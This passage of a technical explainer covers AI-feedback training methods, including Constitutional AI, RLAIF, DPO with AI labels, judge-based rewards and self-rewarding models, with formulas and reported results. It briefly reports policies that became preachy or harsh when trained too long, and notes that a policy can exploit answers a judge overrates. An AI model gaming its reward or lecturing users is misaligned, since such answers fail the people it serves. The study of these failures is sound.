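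With answers sampled from the original model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target of weighted fine-tuning is 60% B and 40% C. This raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 1.40, while the bound guarantees only 0.99. A policy that always gave C would have an expected reward of 2, but its bound is minus infinity because it never gives B, which also has a positive reward. So a single round of training won't find the best policy. Each further round on fresh samples doubles the odds of C against B, raising C to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes more generally that without negative examples a policy stays near its data, which limits its progress until it generates new answers.

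Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in RLHF, but it also changes the target of weighted fine-tuning. Adding 10, for example, changes the weights here from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12. The target becomes 57% A, 31% B and 11% C, hardly different from the original model. Weighting each example by exp(r(y)/β) avoids this problem and makes the target exactly the RLHF optimum.

Constitutional AI gave every revision the same weight. In the formula, this means every answer gets a reward of 1, so all policies have an expected reward of 1 and the bound doesn't help us choose between them. Revision could be treated as a kind of curation, with success defined as giving an answer that the reviser would write, but this reward would reflect only the reviser's habits, whether or not they are good.

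Qin and Springenberg also propose a variant that reweights the examples to tighten the bound, and report a score of 66.7% with it on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports smaller benefits. The variant averaged 31.9 on five mathematics tests, against 30.3 for plain fine-tuning, and some models did worse with it on individual tests. The paper argues for a rival method, which gives more weight to examples to which the policy already assigns high probability.

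Zhu and colleagues prove that the rival method has a tighter bound than plain fine-tuning, but also find that it lets the policy drift far from its starting point. On medical questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4 before training with this method and 29.2 after. Adding a KL penalty raised the score to 42.0. Imitation methods that are closer to reinforcement learning therefore seem to need some of the same safeguards, such as this penalty.

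### Training on written critiques

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) added the selection step that Constitutional AI lacks. People read a model's summary of a Reddit post and described the summary's most important flaw. The model wrote five new versions based on this criticism, then estimated how well each one addressed it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the version with the highest estimate. They derive the method from a target in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, as in RLHF, and then take the extreme case where only the best sampled answer counts.

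With 5,000 training examples, human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries may be due to chance.

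Human comparisons still improved the summaries a lot. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the revision-trained model. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

As in Constitutional AI, much of the improvement in the revisions came from rewriting alone. Evaluators preferred rewrites made without criticism over the original summaries 59.4% of the time. Human criticism raised this to 63.9%, and picking the best of five raised it to 69.1%.

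A more recent approach uses both critiques and a reward during reinforcement learning. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters answers a question, a much larger model criticises the answer, and the smaller model tries again. The training aims to improve the smaller model's first answers, because users usually won't supply a critique.

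The usual algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It can fail when applied to second attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after criticism. Every second attempt then scores the same as the group average, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts, 0.25, which gives each corrected answer a weight of 0.75. They then train the model to produce those corrected answers from the original question alone.

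Fine-tuning only on the correct revisions is a special case of Song and colleagues' method, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline subtracted. It did worse in their tests, which they attribute to the missing baseline, because without one, failed revisions contribute nothing to training. Their own method only approximates reinforcement learning. The second attempts come from a model that has seen a critique, and an exact calculation would reweight them to correct for this. They found that the correction made training unstable, so they left it out and accepted some bias.

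Their second method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn reward. The table shows first-answer scores for both methods.

| Test | Untrained | Reward only (GRPO) | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles, %) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics, %) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10 by a model) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

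The gains are very large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the critiques with a statement that the answer was right or wrong, so the content of the critiques mattered. The critic had 235 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may come from a small model learning what a large one knows. The results don't show that a model could gain as much from its own critiques.

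### Self-distillation

Another group of methods uses no outside critic. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a hint, such as an error message or a correct solution. It goes through the student's answer, rather than writing a new one, and gives its own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

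Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a small example. The model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that it should leave out n. With that feedback in view, the model assigns lower probability to the part of the program that sets the upper limit, and most of the other tokens hardly change. The training signal for each token is

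log teacher(token) − log student(token).

Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. Each token gets its own signal, instead of the whole answer getting one score. Hübotter and colleagues reported 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

The per-token signals add up to log(teacher(y) / student(y)), which has the same form as the reward that DPO recovers from a policy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses this to argue that self-distillation maximises an implicit reward. The argument relies on the assumption that a model shown a good demonstration behaves roughly like the best next policy.

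The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If the revised distribution in the A/B/C example served as the teacher, the implicit rewards would be −1.6 for A, −0.7 for B and 2.0 for C. A reviser that made answers more harmful would also have an implicit reward, and imitating it would maximise that reward equally well, so the equivalence is useful only if the implicit reward tracks what the developer wants.

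*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It first proves that if the reward is 0 or 1 and the teacher is exactly the RLHF optimum for the current policy, then reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and self-distillation all push the weights in the same direction. Such a teacher multiplies every correct answer's probability by one factor and every wrong answer's by another, so imitating it only shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

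Real teachers didn't behave like this. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only some of the test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues used different problems for training and testing, GRPO improved accuracy on the new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points in three models, while self-distillation lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. After training on one science subject, self-distilled models also scored 7.1 to 16.6 points lower on average in other areas, a loss that GRPO didn't cause.

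They also examined the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), where the teacher sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Replacing it with the solution to a different problem made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 63.1% before training to 65.0% with the matching solution, 65.1% with the mismatched one and 65.3% with none. The student gained more when it had to answer without its usual long reasoning, but mainly by copying the style of a teacher that did reason at length. The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and Hübotter and colleagues had found that self-distillation works better in larger models.

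The kind of hint may explain part of the failure. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes leakage, in which the student picks up cues that make sense only to someone who has seen the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that full solutions tend to be useless or harmful as hints, while critiques of the student's own error help.

Companies already use targeted hints. According to Lambert, Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly by having a model look for common bugs in its work and insert a hint where it found one. Cursor combined this with other training signals, including whether the code was correct.

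## How does RLAIF turn a model's comparisons into a reward?

Fine-tuning on revisions trains a model to imitate revised answers without scoring them. The second stage of Constitutional AI adds a score based on a model's comparisons of pairs of answers. These comparisons replace human ones in the RLHF pipeline. Bai and colleagues named this method RLAIF.

RLAIF uses the same form of objective as RLHF, but its reward estimates how likely the labelling model is to prefer an answer. How well this replaces human judgement depends on which answers the labelling model prefers and how confident it is, because its confidence sets the size of the reward.

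### The second stage of Constitutional AI

The model fine-tuned on revisions wrote two answers to each red-team prompt from the first stage. The AI labeller then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The labeller was normally a pretrained model that had not been through RLHF, so its prompt also included worked examples of the task.

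Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, separate from those used for critiques, and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it picks the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi.

The labeller did not have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1. If it gave (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.10, for example, the label was 75% for A. This is called a soft label, while a hard label records only the winner. For a soft label p in favour of the first answer, the reward model's loss becomes

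−p · log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) · log σ(r₂ − r₁).

With p = 1, this is the usual RLHF loss. For any other p, the loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) = p, which means that

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p)).

With a 75% label, the training target is therefore a gap of 1.10 between the scores. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in these experiments. The researchers suspect this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an option given 75% was the better one about 75% of the time.

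The reward model isn't given the principle behind each label, so it learns the average preference across principles. If one response in a pair has a 90% chance of being preferred under one principle and a 50% chance under another, and the two principles are equally common, the best prediction is 70%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 between the responses. Bai and colleagues found that using 16 principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one.

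The reward model's training data combined the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels in the project that gave RLAIF its name. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF. The policy started from the model that had written the answer pairs, so its early answers resembled the text the reward model had learned to score. It trained on the prompts from the first stage and about 965,000 more that a model had generated.

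A developer can change the objective quickly by editing a written principle and running the labeller again, instead of hiring people to relabel the data. Policies trained for too long became harsh towards users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to red-team prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to steer the labeller away from preachy or overreactive answers. This seemed to help, although they judged the improvement only by reading samples.

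### Reasoning and clamped labels

In another version of the experiment, the labeller reasoned step by step before choosing, a method called chain-of-thought. Bai and colleagues used their helpful RLHF model as the labeller because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. Human comparisons therefore shaped both the labeller and the reward model, though those comparisons were about helpfulness, not harm.

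The researchers wrote 438 comparisons, each with a known better answer, and tested their labellers on them. Reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate, but it also made their soft labels overconfident. A model usually names its choice at the end of its reasoning, so it then gives that choice a probability near 1 even when the decision was close.

Such confident labels produce very large rewards. A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 between the two answers. In the formula for the RLHF optimum, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the winning answer against the losing one by 99 when β = 1, and by about 10²⁰ when β = 0.1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers.

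The researchers addressed this by clamping the labels, which means moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60% for their main results. With a 60% label, the target gap is only 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 58 at β = 0.1.

Clamping loses information because nearly every label becomes either 40% or 60%. The reward model can still learn that a choice is close if the labeller picks different winners under different principles, or in similar pairs. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results can also recover soft labels, but it takes more compute. Averaging five samples per question made the labeller slightly more accurate on the 438 comparisons as well.

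The problem is still relevant because, according to Lambert, developers now more commonly have the labeller explain its reasoning and then choose an answer, instead of reading off the probabilities of A and B.

### A pipeline with only AI labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI comparisons, so it could not show whether AI labels alone would be enough. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They took existing datasets of human comparisons for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had a model label the same pairs. They could then train one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

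The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, which had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. Its prompt consisted of instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", in that order. The short instructions contained only the question of which summary was better, while the detailed ones defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like a guide for human annotators. The researchers converted the probabilities of the next token being "1" or "2" into a soft label. When they wanted reasoning, they first asked the model for an explanation, added it to the prompt, and then took the two probabilities.

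The order of the summaries affected which one the model chose. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, which means that its preferred summary changed when the order did. In 94% of those cases it chose the first summary shown. The smallest model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, chose the same position for 56% of pairs, and almost always the second one.

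They corrected for this by averaging the soft labels from the two orders. Suppose an unbiased labeller would give answer X a probability of 73%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and that being shown first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds while being shown second subtracts 1. X then gets 88% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80. If the position effect is 3, X gets 98% when first and 12% when second, and the average is 55%, for a gap of 0.20. In this simple model, the averaged label always favours the answer the unbiased labeller prefers, but a strong position bias leaves little of the original preference in it.

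The rest of the pipeline closely follows RLHF. The reward model, a fine-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small, minimises the soft-label cross-entropy loss given above. A policy of the same size then learns from its scores, using a KL penalty and a simpler algorithm than PPO. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the judgements of a large one. The large model labels each pair once and plays no part in the reinforcement learning, so developers can use a bigger labeller than would be practical if it had to score every new answer.

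AI labels also cost less than human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison by GPT-4 cost $0.06, even when the model judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Lambert puts 2026 prices at less than $0.01 for a piece of AI feedback and $1 or more for a human preference.

A model produced the labels, but people still influenced them by writing the criteria in the prompts. For each task, the researchers also chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with human labels.

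### How often does the labeller agree with people?

Lee and colleagues measured agreement by turning each soft label into a choice and checking it against the human choice. Larger labellers did better on summaries:

| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

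The largest labeller agreed with the human annotator on 78.0% of pairs, which is similar to the 73–77% agreement between people estimated by Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the human labels. However, the 78.0% covers only pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence. Those pairs are probably easier, so the comparison favours the model.

Reasoning helped a little. The table gives PaLM 2 Large's agreement with people, in per cent, for some of the prompts:

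| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instructions, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Short instructions, with two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

With short instructions, reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task. With detailed instructions, it added 0.6 points on summaries and almost nothing on dialogue. Each test used only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

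Averaging over several chains of reasoning also lowered agreement on summaries. With 16 samples, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and it was lowest when the sampling was most random. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five samples. The difference may come from the baseline, since Lee and colleagues compared the average with a single explanation built from the model's most probable tokens. They suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations.

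The policy learns from the labels only through the reward model, so the reward model's accuracy also matters. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels picked the preferred summary 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The gap was 8.2 percentage points for helpfulness and 2.4 for harmlessness. These tests favour the model trained on human labels, because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels.

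A reward model can be more accurate than its labeller. PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels had 62.7% agreement, and the reward model trained on them reached 66.4%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, but a real improvement is plausible because random errors partly cancel out when a model fits many thousands of labels. The reward model still learns the labeller's consistent errors.

A reward model's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be. Labels from the short prompt matched people's choices less often than labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning (76.1% against 78.0%), yet they produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%). But human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. This result compares only two policies, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

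### What the reward now measures

Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as training the reward model to estimate the probability that the AI labeller prefers the first of two answers, instead of the probability that a person does. The Bradley-Terry formula, the KL penalty and the formula for the optimum stay the same as in RLHF.

The two probabilities can differ even when the labeller always picks the answer that most people prefer. A human probability of 73% reflects disagreement or wavering among people, while an AI probability of 73% measures how a single model divides its probability between two tokens. If the human probability is 73% and the labeller gives the same answer 95%, its choice is correct, but its label trains the reward model towards a reward gap of 2.9 instead of 1. An agreement rate can't detect this error because it counts only the choices.

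In the earlier example of a dangerous request, human labels implied rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C. An AI labeller could rank the answers in the same order as people but be overconfident, giving B a 95% preference over A and C a 95% preference over B. Another could be indifferent between B and C but prefer both to A at 88%, as strongly as people prefer C to A, which implies rewards of 0, 2 and 2.

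| Answer | Reference | Human labels, β = 1 | Overconfident labeller, β = 1 | Indifferent labeller, β = 1 | Indifferent labeller, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 60% | 28% | 1% | 17% | 3% |
| B (evasive) | 30% | 38% | 13% | 62% | 73% |
| C (refusal with reasons) | 10% | 34% | 85% | 21% | 24% |

Overconfidence has the same effect here as a weaker KL penalty. Using the human labels and dividing β by 2.9 would produce the same policy, so the developer could correct for the overconfidence by raising β. Clamping has a similar effect to raising β because it shrinks the reward gaps before they reach the policy.

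Indifference is harder to fix. At β = 1, the indifferent labeller makes the policy less harmful than the human labels do, but most of the probability taken from the harmful answer goes to the evasive one, B. B was initially three times as common as C, and equal rewards keep that ratio at every value of β. Lowering β therefore makes harmful answers rarer but can't raise C above 25%. At β = 0.5, the policy's average score under the human rewards is 1.22, compared with 1.59 for a policy trained on human labels.

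A labeller could easily be indifferent in this way if its principle covered only harmfulness, since evasion and refusal are both harmless. Several of the Constitutional AI principles include other criteria, such as thoughtfulness and respect, which give the labeller a reason to prefer C.

Human labels can have the same fault. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues think this probably led them to choose many evasive answers. A reward model trained on those labels would score B higher too. The wording of the question therefore affects the labels in both methods, but in RLAIF the question is part of a prompt that the developer can inspect and change.

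### AI labels without reinforcement learning

The DPO loss does not depend on whether a person or a model labelled the pairs, so DPO with AI labels needs neither a human labeller nor a reinforcement learning loop. In theory, the best policy is still the one RLAIF would reach from the same labels.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that made this combination popular. It contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers to a prompt at once, to keep the scoring consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. Because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes scored its own answers.

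To check GPT-4's judgement, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. These rates are lower than the 78.0% for summaries, but the judges here could also declare a tie, so guessing would give 33% agreement instead of 50%.

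Cui and colleagues themselves used the data to train a reward model for PPO. Trained on UltraFeedback alone, the reward model predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human comparisons from three of those datasets raised the accuracy to 71.0%. The researchers used this second model for reinforcement learning, so the reward came partly from people, as in Constitutional AI.

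In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used DPO instead. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took the answer with the highest average score as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. They preferred a random loser to the worst answer because it gave more variety and made the task harder. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

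Converting the scores into pairs discards the size of GPT-4's preference. An answer that scored 5 against 1 and an answer that scored 4.5 against 4.25 are both recorded simply as preferred. DPO thus receives hard labels, which worked worse than soft ones in Constitutional AI. Tunstall and colleagues report that Zephyr beat Llama 2 Chat 70B, a much larger model trained with RLHF, on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. GPT-4 also graded that test, so the result is stronger evidence that Zephyr learned to give answers GPT-4 scores highly than that people would prefer its answers.

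Recent training reports describe the same basic method, with more attention to how the pairs are built. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese models. The developers sampled several answers from their fine-tuned models and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score them. Unlike Zephyr, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They used a separate prompt to score safety from 1 to 5. They also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, since the policy might otherwise learn to prefer a certain length.

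A stronger judge does not guarantee better training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an attempt to update an UltraFeedback-style pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The model trained on the new data was worse than one trained on the older dataset. The developers changed both parts at once, so the new judge may not have caused the decline. Newer models may write answers that are too similar in quality for a model to learn much from comparing them.

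The final Olmo 3 data included GPT-judged pairs built to account for the difference between the answers, as well as unjudged pairs. In the unjudged pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The label rests on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, so strictly speaking these pairs contain no AI feedback. They also had a length bias, because larger models write longer answers.

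An AI labeller can also serve mainly as a filter. *FinTrace* (2026), a project on financial tasks that need many calls to outside tools, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each of the model's attempts with a reference solution. The researchers discarded ties and pairs in which Claude preferred the model's attempt, so the reference is the winner in every training pair and Claude's judgement decides only which pairs to include. They showed Claude the two solutions in random order to reduce position bias, which takes half as many calls as judging each pair in both orders. A biased judge can still get individual pairs wrong, and such an error either removes a useful pair or admits one in which the model's attempt was just as good.

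## What changes when a judge scores answers directly?

In the pipelines described so far, an AI labeller compares pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict its choices. Developers can skip both steps by having a model, called the judge, score each answer the policy writes and using that score as the reward.

When a judge scores answers directly, the policy maximises the judge's average score, usually minus a KL penalty. The score is now a rating on a scale that somebody wrote, rather than an estimate of the chance that one answer beats another. Its usefulness seems to depend mostly on how much the judge knows about what a good answer should contain.

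### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. The judge's prompt contains an instruction, the source text and the policy's answer. For summaries, the instruction asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is awful and 10 is perfect. For dialogue, a 10 means perfectly helpful and honest. As with pairwise labels, the researchers read off probabilities instead of waiting for the judge to write something. They take the probability of each score from 1 to 10, rescale these to add up to 1, and compute the average

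s(y) = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10).

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9. The weighted average is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. Lee and colleagues then rescale this average to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is (7.7 − 5.5) / 4.5, or about 0.49.

The average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, carries more information than the most likely score. An answer with a probability of 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 8 averages 7.1, so the policy can learn that it is worse than an answer whose most likely score is also 7 but whose average is higher. But an answer that the judge thinks is equally likely to deserve a 4 or a 10 averages 7, the same as one that the judge is certain deserves a 7.

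With r(y) as the converted score, direct RLAIF maximises

(1 − β) · E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy, reference).

Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. Dividing their objective by 1 − β gives the usual RLHF objective with a penalty strength of 0.053. At that strength, if scores are converted linearly to rewards, one extra point from the judge multiplies an answer's odds under the optimal policy by about 68.

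A reward model trained on comparisons gives a much higher reward to an answer with a trivial improvement that everyone notices, whereas a judge that rates answers directly can raise the score by only a tenth of a point. But the method counts a step from 3 to 4 exactly as much as a step from 9 to 10, even though nothing in it ensures that the two steps are equally valuable.

The main argument for removing the reward model is that it becomes stale. It normally learns from the initial policy's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves and its answers move away from that training data. Refitting the reward model helps but is slow. An off-the-shelf judge wasn't trained specifically on those early answers, so it doesn't go stale in this way, although the policy can still find answers that the judge overrates.

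The disadvantage is that every answer now needs a call to the judge. Lee and colleagues trained their summarisation policies for eight passes over about 117,000 Reddit posts. With one answer per post in each pass, that comes to over 900,000 scores, whereas the reward model needed labels for only 92,000 pairs. To save compute, they used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, which was no bigger than the reward model it replaced. They therefore gave up the much larger labeller that ordinary RLAIF can use.

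Human evaluators still preferred summaries from the policy that a small model scored directly to those from a policy trained through a reward model on the same small model's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the labeller's judgement and becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data. The experiment doesn't test these two explanations separately.

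Judges have also become much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which Gemini 3 Flash scored roughly 12,800 answers on about seven criteria each. The judging cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer.

### A model that trains on its own scores

In the dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the policy started as the same model, but only the policy changed during training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change as well, because they thought a fixed reward model would eventually limit the policy's improvement.

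The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples. One had 3,200 answers written by people. The other had 1,630 model-written evaluations, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. The researchers included only evaluations whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people did.

Then, in each round of self-rewarding, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times, adding a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged the three scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and dropped the pair if their scores tied. They trained the model with DPO on these pairs, 3,964 in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The new model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

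| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on the examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3 |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7 |

The model became better at answering, according to GPT-4, and slightly better at judging. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts blind and found the same trend. But the average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length, and they acknowledge that length may account for some of the gain. The model did not improve on GSM8K math problems, which they attribute partly to seed data with few reasoning problems.

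The self-rewarding loop also relied on human rankings and an outside model. Without the 1,630 evaluations, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time. The evaluations added 13.6 points and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.0, so most of the judge's improvement came from a small set of examples filtered by human rankings. Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints determined when each DPO run stopped. The wording of the judge's prompt mattered even more. A different five-point prompt, which described each level instead of adding up points, cut the agreement of the model without evaluation training from 65.1% to 26.6%.

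Self-Refine also has a model judge its own output, but the model uses the critique to rewrite that output, and its weights stay the same. In self-rewarding, the justification isn't used after the model has given its score. The score only determines which answers go into the training pair, but training on that pair changes how the model answers every later prompt.

### What self-rewarding maximises

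Each round uses the usual DPO objective, except that the preferences come from the model itself and the reference model is normally the one from the previous round.

Because the reference model changes each round, the KL penalty implicit in DPO limits how far the model can move in each round but not how far it can move overall. If the judge's implied rewards never changed, two rounds at β = 1 would have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5, and four rounds the same as one at β = 0.25. In the earlier example with a harmful answer, an evasive one and a reasoned refusal, the share of reasoned refusals would rise from 34% after one round to 66% after two and 95% after four. In practice the judge changes too, so the process does not maximise any fixed quantity.

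A model's score for its own answer must also contain information that its probabilities don't. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model already gives the answer. With β = 1, the RLHF optimum squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The example's starting model gives the harmful answer 60% of the time, the evasive one 30% and the refusal 10%. These would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Training would make the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, which helps only if that answer was right.

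A judge prompted with criteria can do better than this if checking an answer is easier than writing one. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly. It treats RLAIF with the model as its own judge as a consistency objective, which multiplies the log-probability of each answer by the score the same model gives it. Training brings the model's answers into line with its evaluations, so if the evaluations are wrong, the model can become perfectly consistent and still give bad answers.

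### Where the gains stop

Yuan and colleagues ran only a few rounds and expected the improvement to level off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of DPO with Llama 3.1 8B. In the fourth round, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, still rose, from 17.1% to 19.7%. Its scores on two other tests fell slightly, from 9.4 to 8.8 on Arena-Hard and from 5.74 to 5.66 on MT-Bench. The margin of error on Arena-Hard was about 1.3 points either way, so these scores seem to have leveled off rather than declined.

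Their explanation is that the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. Over the four rounds, the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. DPO's update is proportional to

∇ log policy(winner) − ∇ log policy(loser),

where ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely. When the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the two directions almost cancel and little training signal remains.

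To test this, Wang and colleagues took rejected answers from the original model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next-generation model to supply better winning answers. Two rounds reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval, using about as much compute as four ordinary rounds. Using old rejected answers without the temporary model reached 29.1% after four rounds, so restoring the contrast between winning and rejected answers probably accounted for most of the gain. The fix made much less difference for Llama 3.1 70B, where the win rate was 33.7% with it and 32.9% without.

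The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the judge. DPO on answers trains the model to write them and improves its judging only as a side effect, so the quality of its feedback levels off. The survey describes a remedy called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations and trains on the resulting rankings.

The results of Wang and colleagues give some support to both explanations. Ordinary self-rewarding improved significantly when they replaced self-scoring with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, while a 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the model itself. So a better judge helps, and so does a better choice of pairs. Neither change addresses the weakness in mathematics that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes to existing methods. In that paper, the model judges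 individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can often score maths and coding answers without a judge. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against test cases. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The average reward is therefore the probability of passing, so RLVR maximises the chance that the policy's answer passes the check, minus a KL penalty if the developer uses one.

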